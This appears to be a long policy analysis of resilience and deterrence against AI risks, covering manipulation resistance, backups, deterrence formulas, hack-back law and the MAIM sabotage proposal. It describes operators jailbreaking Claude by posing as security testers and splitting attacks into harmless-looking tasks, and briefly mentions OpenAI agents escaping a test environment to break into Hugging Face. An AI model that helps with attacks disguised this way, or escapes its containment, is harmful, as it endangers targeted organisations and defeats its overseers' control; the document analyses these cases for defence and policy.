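If people could recognise manipulation as it happened, nobody would need to correct each falsehood afterwards. A 2023 review, *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, covers three comparisons in which researchers prepared people to resist persuasion tactics. The prepared groups believed conspiracy theories less, by 0.3 to 0.56 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62% to 71% of unprepared people believe the theories more strongly than the average prepared person does. The benefit is modest, and the review came out too early to cover people facing AI as persuasive as the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

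Labelling messages as AI-written may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that did not find that such labels made messages less persuasive. Suspicion about the AI's motives seems to matter more. In a 2026 trial, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. However, it was arguing for the view that most academic economists hold, under instructions not to deceive anyone, so suspicion made people harder to persuade of something probably true. A warning that makes people distrust all AI would make it less persuasive when it corrects false beliefs as well as when it lies.

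An attacker can also adapt to whatever people have learned. If people learn to check facts, the attacker's AI can mislead them with true statements. When researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate, it picked out suggestive facts, left out the context, and still raised belief in conspiracies slightly. An attacker could also try thousands of approaches on real people and keep those that work, so a training course that does well in a trial may do much worse against someone who has studied the course.

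Habits that don't depend on judging an argument should hold up better. If a bank employee always rings customers back on a known number before moving a large sum, an AI's ability to imitate a customer's voice matters much less.

### Judging well together

Officials in a crisis have to make decisions that no fixed habit covers. Suppose five of them must decide whether the city's water is poisoned, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently and take a vote, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five accept the same AI's answer, they are right as often as the AI is. An AI that is right 95% of the time would do better than the vote, but an attacker who tampers with it can mislead all five officials at once. The officials could protect themselves by writing down their own views before they consult the AI, and by sending a chemist to test the tap water.

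An attacker could also target the officials personally. *Building global resilience to AI risks*, from the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, suggests training key people to resist manipulation, bribery and blackmail by advanced AI.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, worries more broadly that AI may speed up technology more than the wisdom needed to use it, giving people more opportunities to make serious mistakes before they understand the choices. This could happen because progress in technology is easier to measure than progress in wisdom. For example, an engineer can test whether a new weapon works, but there is no comparable test of whether building it was wise.

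Dai suggests research to make AI better at philosophy. One objection is that conflicts come mostly from competition for limited resources, so AI would do more good by finding deals that benefit both sides. Dai replies that many wars are at least as much about ideology as about resources, and that expanding trade between Europe and Russia did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine. The persuasion experiments give some support to Dai's worry, since AI has become much better at changing people's minds and people still struggle to tell when it is lying.

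### Keeping services running

A hospital or power company can prepare for an outage without knowing who will cause it. When hackers cut the power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015, power company staff went to the substations and switched it back on by hand within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. A company that gives a job to AI may stop training people to do it, and lose the ability to do it by hand without noticing.

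Backups need to be somewhere an attacker can't reach. In 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread through the shipping company Maersk and wiped almost all the servers that controlled logins to its network. Each server held a copy of the others' data, but that didn't help because the program reached nearly all of them. One copy survived, in Ghana, because a power cut happened to have knocked that server offline.

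Working by hand is slow, so an attack can cause delays long after the computers are back. Suppose a hospital laboratory normally processes 1,000 samples a day, can do 400 by hand, and loses its computers for a week. It ends the week with a backlog of 4,200. If it can then process 1,200 a day, it clears 200 of the backlog each day and needs another three weeks to catch up. If staff could do 800 a day by hand, the backlog would be only 1,400 and would take one week to clear.

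Organisations also need a plan for the first few hours of an attack, including who may disconnect a system and which services to restore first. Bernardi and colleagues recommend drills for restarting a power grid. During an exercise, staff may discover that nobody can read the backup files, or that the emergency phone numbers are stored on the network they have just switched off. The evidence for such exercises comes more from experience than from controlled trials, but running them is much less disruptive than discovering these problems during an attack.

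The dangerous system may sometimes be an AI that the hospital itself uses. Founders Pledge recommends ways to disconnect dangerous AI systems quickly, which will be much easier if users can manage without them. A leading developer should plan for its own models to be disconnected too. If thousands of hospitals depend on Magma's model, suspending it for safety reasons would cause thousands of outages, so Magma may hesitate when it should act.

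### Who has paid for resilience?

Governments have funded some of the research and tools. The UK's AISI supported the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The American research agency DARPA ran a competition to build AI that finds and repairs software flaws. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) wants the US government to do the same for biosecurity and disinformation, and to provide tested tools and instructions for small utilities, schools and local governments.

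Microsoft has funded outside organisations to build resilience, according to Bernardi and colleagues. Founders Pledge gave $156,770, roughly enough to pay one specialist for a year, to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could spot early warnings of AI danger and respond to incidents. Founders Pledge also argues that donors have neglected resilience in favour of preventing dangerous systems from being deployed.

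*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, compares national AI strategies. China's plans call for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the American plan also includes some useful measures. But Jackson finds that neither country treats the ability to cope with AI accidents as a way to get ahead of its rivals, and thinks both are missing an opportunity.

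### Could the more resilient side win?

Jackson expects frequent accidents as companies connect AI agents to systems that are already complicated. Jackson draws on Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. On this view, whoever develops advanced AI first then faces a longer competition, won by whoever gains the most after subtracting the losses from accidents.

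In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up gets the technology later but has 5% lower costs from accidents, and eventually overtakes the winner. How long this takes can be worked out. Suppose AI brings each side benefits of *b* a year, costs the winner *c* a year, and reaches the runner-up *T* years late. The runner-up draws level

*t* = *T*(*b* − 0.95*c*) / (0.05*c*)

years after the winner started. With a six-month delay and benefits of 100 a year, this takes about 1.6 years if the winner's costs are 90, but about 90 years if they are 10. So a small advantage in resilience matters a great deal if accidents cancel out most of what AI brings, and very little otherwise. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the winner uses its AI to build better AI or to hold its rivals back, in which case the runner-up might never catch up.

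Even so, Jackson's argument gives a government a selfish reason to invest in resilience, whatever other countries do. The investment could also limit the harm if an accident caused by a less cautious project spread across borders.

### Resilience or nonproliferation?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that resilience, rather than nonproliferation, should be the main approach to AI risk. In their view, limits on the spread of powerful AI would be very hard to enforce and would concentrate control in a few companies, so that a failure at one of them could affect everybody. They would rather have many institutions defend themselves close to where the harm occurs. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check who sent the email and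 where its links lead.

Like Toner, Bernardi and colleagues doubt that controls can keep up as training gets cheaper, and they point out that restrictions also hinder useful work. But they want adaptation to complement controls, not replace them.

The case for relying on resilience is strongest for harms such as phishing and blackouts, which happen often enough for people to learn from them and leave most of society able to help with repairs. Jackson's scenarios also stop short of human extinction. If an engineered disease killed most people, or an AI system or a dictator took power permanently, even a more resilient society would have no later chance to recover. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some harms could become permanent if they go unchecked even for a short time.

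If the chance of such a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is about 61%, however well hospitals recover from lesser attacks. Halving the yearly risk raises that chance to about 78%.

Some forms of resilience could reduce that yearly risk. Founders Pledge's use of the word includes measures that increase the ability an AI system would need to disempower humanity, such as reliable ways to shut it down and a ban on using advanced AI to control nuclear weapons. A city that can run its own water pumps by hand is also harder to blackmail. But people can't improve these defences by trial and error if they might not recover from the first failure, so there is still a case for also restricting access where the harm could be that severe.

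## Which actors can be deterred, and what could a company threaten?

Patches and backups limit the damage an attacker can do. Deterrence is meant to stop someone from deciding to attack, so it depends on what that person wants, fears and believes. A threat that would stop a company with shareholders may have no effect on a terrorist. As a private company, Magma can lawfully threaten very little by itself.

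### Denial, punishment and assurance

Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) gave a single theory of deterrence and defence, which writers on military strategy had long treated as separate subjects. Deterrence by punishment works only if someone knows whom to punish. Deterrence by denial, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed, doesn't require identifying the attacker, because patching a server makes it harder for anyone to break into.

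A threat also needs what the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, called a "corresponding assurance" that the target will be spared if it complies. He wrote that the target must know which behaviour will bring the harm and which will prevent it. If Magma threatens to cut off a rival that publishes a dangerous model, the rival must believe that it will keep its access if it holds the model back. If it expects to lose access anyway, the threat gives it no reason to hold the model back.

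The target must also believe the threat. Schelling, quoted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026), observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that those troops would defend France. Countries sometimes bluff, and sometimes mean a threat but later change their minds. A company can do the same, especially if carrying out the threat would mean losing a large customer. It can make its threats more believable by limiting its ability to back down, for example with a contract that ends automatically if the customer skips an agreed safety test.

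### When does a threat work?

A common formula, given in the article *Deterrence theory*, compares the expected cost of an act with its expected benefit. For a dangerous AI project or a cyberattack, it helps to separate the chance of finding the culprit from the chance of punishing it. An actor holds back when

*p* × *q* × *C* > *B*,

where *p* is the chance that someone identifies the actor in time, *q* is the chance that whoever made the threat then carries it out, *C* is the cost to the actor if they do, and *B* is what the actor expects to gain. The numbers below are only illustrative.

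| Situation | *p* | *q* | *C* | *B* | *pqC* | Does the actor hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances of identification and punishment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 12.5 | yes |
| The actor is harder to identify | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 7.5 | no |
| Still hard to identify, but defences halve the gain | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 7.5 | yes |

The last row shows how denial and punishment work together. *B* is the value of success multiplied by the chance of success, so good patching lowers *B*. A punishment that was too uncertain to deter an attack before patching may then be enough to deter it.

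All of these quantities are the actor's own estimates. A secret way of tracing attackers may help Magma catch more of them, but it won't deter anyone who doesn't know about it.

Schelling's point about assurance can be added to the formula. If *r* is the chance that the actor suffers the same punishment even though it held back, the condition becomes

(*pq* − *r*) × *C* > *B*.

With the numbers in the first row, a 10% chance of undeserved punishment reduces the left side from 12.5 to 7.5, so deterrence fails. Deterrence works only if *r* is below 5%. A company or government that accuses the wrong people weakens its own threats, and making the punishment harsher doesn't help if *r* is as large as *pq*.

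### Companies and governments

A rival company is in many ways the easiest actor to deter. It has an address, a bank account, customers and managers who plan to stay in business. If it publishes an open-weight model, everyone knows who did it, so *p* is close to 1. But *q* is low where no law forbids the release, because the rival has no fine to fear, however large a fine would be in theory. With *C* at 50 and *B* at 10, *q* has to exceed 20% to deter the release. A legislature could achieve that with a law that the courts reliably enforce, but Magma can't achieve it just by stating its disapproval.

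The rival is much harder to identify if it does something dangerous inside its own buildings, such as giving an untested model unrestricted internet access. Outsiders may find out only when an employee speaks up or something goes wrong.

A state has more to lose than any company, but few actors can punish it. Another government may hesitate to do so for fear of retaliation. Prosecutors can charge individual hackers, but those who stay at home under their own government's protection have little to fear. A state may also have much to gain, since a government that believes AI will decide its security will accept heavy losses to stay in the race. Magma can close a government's accounts, but only other states can threaten much more than that, including sabotage of its AI projects.

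### Criminals and terrorists with an open-weight model

No developer can monitor a gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, so *p* is lower than it would be if the gang used Magma's servers. Investigators can still look for the stolen money, the servers used in the attack and any computing power the gang rented.

Denial matters more here because it works even when *p* is zero. A thief who gains 20 from a successful attack and spends 2 on each attempt loses money on average if fewer than one attempt in ten succeeds. AI makes attempts cheaper. If an attempt costs only 0.2, defenders have to keep the success rate below one in a hundred to make attacks unprofitable.

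Some terrorists don't fear punishment. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recalled the chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who supplies anarchists with explosives. The London police know who he is, but they leave him alone because he carries a bomb and would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him. Identification is certain, but *q* is close to zero, and he has little to lose because he is prepared to die.

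Even so, such a group may care about failing. If its members expect screening software to stop their DNA order, or expect a city to be running normally the day after an attack, they may choose another plan. That plan could also be deadly, so deterrence by denial in one area can move the danger to another. The people a terrorist depends on are often easier to deter. For example, a DNA supplier that could lose its business for skipping checks has good reason to refuse the order.

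### A developer that thinks its system is safe

Suppose a developer believes that its new system has only a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. Going ahead would bring a gain of 10. The legal penalty for an accident is 50, and the developer is sure that the authorities would identify it as responsible and impose the penalty. The expected penalty is then only 0.5, so the developer goes ahead. If the true chance of an accident is 30%, the expected penalty is 15, which is more than the gain, but the developer doesn't know that.

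Raising the penalty doesn't solve this. To deter a developer that believes the 1% figure, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000, which may be far more than the company is worth. A bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe, and its managers know this when they decide whether to go ahead. If ten developers judge the same danger, the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to go ahead.

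Threats can work on such a developer if the penalty is for skipping a precaution. Suppose the law requires an outside safety test that costs 2, and a developer that skips it has a 25% chance of being caught and penalised 50. The expected penalty is 12.5, which is more than the test costs. If the developer expects the law to be enforced, it will pay for the test even if it doubts there will be an accident and considers the test a waste of money. The results may then change its mind about the danger.

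This distinction matters for the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI evidently expected its test environment to contain them. The threat of prosecution for hacking would have done little to prevent an escape that OpenAI didn't expect. A penalty for running such tests without an independent check of the environment might have done more.

A rule requiring precautions can only cover those that someone has thought of, and a developer may do the minimum needed to pass inspection. Inspectors also have to be able to see what the developer is doing, which is hard with a company and much harder with a secret government project. But even an imperfect rule about precautions is better than penalties for accidents, which have no effect on a developer that is certain it won't have one.

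### What a company can lawfully do

Magma can refuse to serve a customer, and it can say in advance what would lead it to refuse. How much this hurts depends on the next best model the customer could use. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind, the customer loses four to eight months of progress, which may be a serious loss to a software firm but not to a patient spy agency. So the threat weakens as Magma's lead shrinks. Magma also can't deter a rival by threatening to withhold its best model if the rival never had access to it.

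Magma can publish evidence about a rival's model. Anthropic did this when it reported how easily people could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Such evidence may discourage business customers from using the model or persuade a regulator to act. But readers will reasonably discount evidence from a competitor, so Magma should publish enough detail for an independent tester to repeat the work.

A company can also report attackers to the authorities and warn other developers. At a December 2025 hearing, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified that the company shares technical signs of an attack with other leading developers under threat-sharing agreements (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He wanted stronger channels for sharing them with the government too. A 2015 US law protected companies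 from some of the legal risks of sharing such information, but it was due to expire a month after the hearing.

Magma could support laws that make developers liable for harm and require outside audits. Such laws would deter more companies than Magma's own threats, because a court can fine a company that has never bought anything from Magma. Magma would be more convincing if it accepted the same audits before the law required them. Otherwise, legislators may suspect that a rich company is asking for rules that its smaller rivals can't afford.

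Finally, Magma could ask the companies that sell chips or rent out computing power to set safety conditions for their customers. A supplier could require any developer training a very large model to pass an outside test first. Control over computing power gives suppliers strong influence over developers, and Graham called computing power the single most important input into powerful models. But a supplier that sets conditions may lose business to one that doesn't, and AI companies that jointly refuse to deal with a rival may break antitrust law.

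Graham himself proposed restricting China's access to advanced chips. That could slow Chinese developers, but it wouldn't deter them, because they would lose the chips however carefully they behaved. To deter them, the United States would have to offer chips only to developers that met certain conditions. President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, over the objections of Representative Shri Thanedar and others. So a threat to withhold chips depends on decisions that Magma doesn't make.

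### Who was GTG-1002?

A company can also name an attacker publicly. Anthropic did this in November 2025, when it reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

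Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days. This was quick, but some intrusions had already succeeded. Anthropic also saw evidence that the group had given other teams access to breached systems, which they could keep using without Claude.

The report gave no evidence that the group was Chinese or worked for the state. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted this and quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who complained of "accusations made without evidence".

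Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, later described some of the evidence in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that it chose targets China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham told Congress that they also kept to Chinese lunch breaks.

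The working hours are weak evidence. Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines share China's time zone, and anyone who wanted to frame China could keep Chinese office hours. The holiday narrows the possibilities, but an impostor could take the same day off. An overlap in infrastructure is harder to fake and would be much more persuasive, but Anthropic hasn't published the details. Klein said there was further evidence that he couldn't disclose.

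The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses, that let others recognise the same attacker. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately with technology firms and research labs. Keeping them private makes sense because publishing them would tell the attackers what to change, but it means everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's word. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also wanted more detail, but about how much the AI had contributed rather than who was behind the attack.

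Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, an American company's model, when they could use a private one of their own without an American company watching. She suggested that they wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. If she is right, naming them did not punish them and may have rewarded them. However, the group spread its work over many accounts and hid its traffic behind an obfuscated network, which suggests it was trying to avoid detection. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than anything else they had.

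MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". This is more cautious than Anthropic's wording, because a link to China does not necessarily mean the state is involved. Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) were less careful, relying on Anthropic's account when they wrote to the White House's cyber director about the campaign within three weeks.

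Anthropic had enough evidence to close the accounts. A company only needs to know that someone is using an account to attack people, whatever the user's nationality. To justify sanctions on a government, it would need evidence that could convince other governments. Anthropic is also not a neutral witness, since Graham used the same testimony to argue for chip restrictions on China. The accusation is still probably right, but the company could make such accusations more credible by showing the private evidence to an independent panel, as it did with its results on encryption.

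Publicity and account bans haven't deterred everyone. A misuse report Anthropic published in September 2026 covers dozens of labelled groups, although some of the increase in their number may be due to better detection.

### Why a company may not hack back

American law forbade Anthropic from breaking into GTG-1002's servers to delete the data the group had stolen. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission and has no general exception for victims. According to Mondaq's *License To Hack?* (2026), the law also traditionally barred companies from flooding an attacker's servers with traffic or planting malware on them. A company that physically sabotaged a rival's data centre would also be committing a crime, however dangerous it thought the rival's model was.

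Besides preserving public order, these limits reduce the risk of retaliating against the wrong target. A computer that appears to be attacking Magma may belong to a hospital whose network the attacker has taken over. Schneier's *Is "Hackback" Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* (2026) makes this point and compares hacking back to the old practice of licensing private ships to attack a country's enemies. Retaliation against the wrong computer harms an innocent owner and raises *r* in the formula above.

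Companies can do some of this work through the courts. In 2011, Microsoft used civil lawsuits to take down Rustock, a network of hijacked computers. But even supervised action can harm innocent third parties. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) reports that critics objected to this harm when Microsoft took down a similar network, Citadel, in 2013.

### What changes when a government acts with it?

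In March 2026, the White House published a cyber strategy that promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. IR Global objected that a strategy can't amend a criminal law. CyberScoop reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said he wasn't talking about companies running offensive campaigns. Five months later, the president signed a memorandum that lets some companies take part in such campaigns.

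*New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, describes a program under which approved companies may secretly enter a criminal group's systems to gather information, or disrupt and destroy those systems. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve and supervise each operation. A company has to put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. It must stop at once if it finds it has hit an American target by mistake, and it must warn the government if an operation might kill someone or amount to a use of force under international law.

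This could raise both *q* and *C* for attacks by criminal gangs. A gang that ignored Magma's complaints might lose its servers, and the government can add arrests and sanctions. But according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the programme covers only foreign, non-government groups that engage in cybercrime. It gives Magma no right to attack a rival developer for being careless. If Anthropic is right that a government sponsored GTG-1002, that group would probably fall outside the programme too. So whether a company may join an attack on a group's servers can depend on whom the hackers work for, which is the hardest part of attribution to establish.

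Government approval also doesn't remove the legal risk. Cooley warns that people harmed by an operation might still be able to sue the company in the United States, and that the country hosting the servers could prosecute it under its own laws. Mondaq adds that criminals may retaliate against participating companies. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the memorandum lacked details that would decide whether the programme works.

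A company that acts with a government gives up control over the threat. Magma may tell a rival that it won't be penalised if it delays its release, but officials who want to weaken that rival for other reasons can penalise it anyway. The rival would therefore have to believe the government's assurance as well as Magma's.

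## Would threats of sabotage between states restrain dangerous projects?

A company can't lawfully disable a rival's data centre, but governments have used cyberattacks and air strikes against other countries' weapons programmes. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to gain dominance through AI, in the hope that none would try.

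### What would trigger an attack?

The proposal is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of mental work. A government whose rival was about to build it would fear that the rival might use it to develop overwhelming weapons or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that no superpower would wait to find out which of these would happen.

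Their main example of a project worth attacking is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. Each generation could speed up work on the next, so a developer that started a few months ahead might soon be too far ahead to catch.

A government would begin by spying on such a project. If it saw something it considered intolerable, it could move on to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measure gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether anything harsher is necessary.

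To stop this from turning into a war, governments would tell each other in advance which projects they might attack. They would build data centres in remote places, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting the data centres so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a race. Over time, agreed inspections would replace some of the spying.

### A safe leader would also be a target

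MAIM could help Magma restrain reckless projects abroad, which it can't do by itself. Such a project may not care whether Magma refuses to do business with it, but its government may restrain it to avoid losing a data centre. The threat could even work on a developer that ignores penalties for accidents because it wrongly believes its system is safe. The developer would still know whether it was about to start a recursion and so risk sabotage.

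But Magma is ahead, so it could probably start one first. Foreign spies who see its AI systems take over its research may be unable to tell that the systems are safe. Even proof of safety would leave the rival with another fear, because an AI system that reliably does what its owner wants could also help its owner dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

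*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a formal game. A state close to a decisive advantage signals that it won't abuse that advantage, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leading state gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. A signal should reassure the rival only if an aggressive state would be unwilling to send it or would be worse off if it later broke its word, so a speech should not reassure the rival.

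In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney suggests a stronger measure, in which the United States could write into its AI systems' rules that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a successor without this rule. The rules would still hold after the United States had become too powerful for anyone to punish. But China would need some way to check that they were in place, and Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits on itself.

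MAIM also conflicts with Magma's need to protect its model weights. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work have a reason not to want the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals must be able to see what a project is doing and disrupt it without missiles. Weaknesses that let in a foreign intelligence service may also let thieves steal the weights. One reader, commenting on an article by Delaney and Peter Wildeford, counted stealing weights as a form of sabotage under MAIM, since it narrows the gap between countries.

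Better cybersecurity could make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is better than a race because mutual threats would slow both sides down. But it warns that developers may use AI to fix so many flaws in their own software that cyberattacks stop working. Rivals could then threaten each other only with missiles, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

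### Can governments see what their rivals are doing?

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. He wrote the essay for MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence. MAIM's critics and supporters mostly argue about five practical questions: whether governments can see a rival's progress, agree on a red line, delay a project for long enough, make their threats believable, and keep the conflict limited.

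Satellites can spot a large data centre and customs records can show where chips are going, but new training methods leave no such trace. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. He adds that the work is spread across many separate laboratories, and that a government might spread false information to make its projects look less advanced.

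Arnold worries that American spies might miss a new kind of model until it was too late, or that they might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and recommend an attack. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival has secretly started a recursion. Suppose also that spies would detect a real one 90% of the time, but would raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there was none. If they raise the alarm, there is only about a 27% chance that they are right.

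Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. Frightened governments might attack on bad evidence even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and the proposal at least adds talks and inspections. This reply is fair only if the talks and inspections happen, because adopting the threats without them would make governments' mistakes more dangerous.

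Abecassis found that the plan for getting inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept them, but a government can't credibly threaten to punish a recursion that it can't detect, and it may need inspectors to detect one. It could instead threaten something else that the rival values, but that would look a lot like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage, which governments already practise, and said in 2025 that security at most AI laboratories was "remarkably lax". Espionage makes the first threats more plausible, but that may not last if the laboratories improve their security.

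### Where is the red line?

A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI research may pass gradually from people to machines, with models first writing some of the code, then running experiments, then choosing which experiments to run. A government could move ahead in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war. Abecassis calls this salami slicing, as do Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

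Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to find out how destructive it would have to be. Talks can make a vague threshold clearer, and if they fail, an early act of sabotage shows the rival that it has gone too far.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Everybody can see when a cyberattack shuts down a power grid, but people outside a laboratory may not notice when its last human researchers stop making important decisions. A vague line also makes it harder to assure a cautious developer that it will be left alone. To avoid provoking anyone, Magma needs to know how much of its research it may automate.

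Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can monitor these activities more easily. But such a line would also stop useful AI, including whatever Magma could build safely and use to protect people.

### Is there enough time to act?

Sabotage can stop a recursion only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *W*,

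where *W* is the time between the rival's crossing the red line and the point at which nobody can stop it. That point may come before superintelligence does, for example if the project's AI becomes good enough to defend its data centres.

Suppose spies need eight weeks to recognise a recursion, ministers need three more to agree on a response, and an attack takes another two to take effect. The attack would then take effect after 13 weeks, which is in time if *W* is six months but nine weeks too late if *W* is four weeks.

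People disagree widely about *W*. Abecassis thinks a recursion could plausibly go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. Delaney points out that MAIM needs progress to happen at an intermediate speed. If progress is too fast, the rival finds out too late, and if it is too slow, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking.

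Escalating gradually, which is meant to prevent a war, also takes time. Suppose the same government tries four measures of increasing severity. Each takes five weeks to approve and carry out, and after each of the first three the government waits four weeks to see whether the rival backs down. With the eight weeks for detection, the whole process takes 40 weeks. If *W* is six months, that is too long, though there would have been time for a single attack. A government that expects a six-month recursion therefore has a reason to skip the milder steps.

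Moving the red line earlier makes *W* longer. But an earlier line also covers more ordinary work, so governments would more often have to decide whether harmless work was a threat.

### How much delay does sabotage buy?

A developer whose training run is sabotaged can restart from a saved copy of the model. Destroying its chips does more damage, but an attacker has to destroy a lot of them to cause a long delay. Suppose a project has six months of computing left and can spread the work evenly over the chips that survive. If it loses 11% of them, it finishes about three weeks late. The attacker would have to destroy half of them to delay it by six months.

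The 11% figure comes from Stuxnet, the best-known cyberattack on machinery. This computer worm, widely believed to be American and Israeli, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. According to Abecassis, it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. American officials said it delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Outside analysts disputed this, because Iran replaced the broken machines within months and continued to enrich uranium.

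Bombing can destroy a whole site, but the owner may then build another in secret. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon ten years later. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, and that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a much larger secret programme. Inspectors discovered the extent of that programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb and, if it did, by how long.

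Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easier to disrupt. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to put underground easily. They also say the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure, because a developer might spread its training over many sites or build hardened ones. Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

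Abecassis argues that the threat of a delay would do little to deter a government that hopes to dominate the world, but even a temporary delay can remove a country's lead. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. Sabotage that delayed US projects by six months would have closed that gap, as long as China's own projects kept running.

Threats of sabotage might not restrain dangerous projects, because the United States could retaliate against a state that sabotaged its own. In the strategy games that Abecassis has watched, players representing the United States and a rival state often sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides' projects but stopped neither. A few games are weak evidence about real governments, but if governments acted the same way, both sides could still be heading for the same danger, only more slowly.

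### Would anyone believe the threat?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, objected that a country loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack, so it may as well try. If success is worth 100 and the attempt costs 20, trying is worthwhile on average as long as sabotage works less than 80% of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to this. The threat applies to especially risky ways of developing AI, such as a recursion, and a country that avoids them can continue the rest of its work, so giving in is far from losing everything. Even a country that goes ahead will have to divert money from research to protection. The answer depends on the attacker sparing the permitted work, which is difficult if both kinds of work run in the same data centre.

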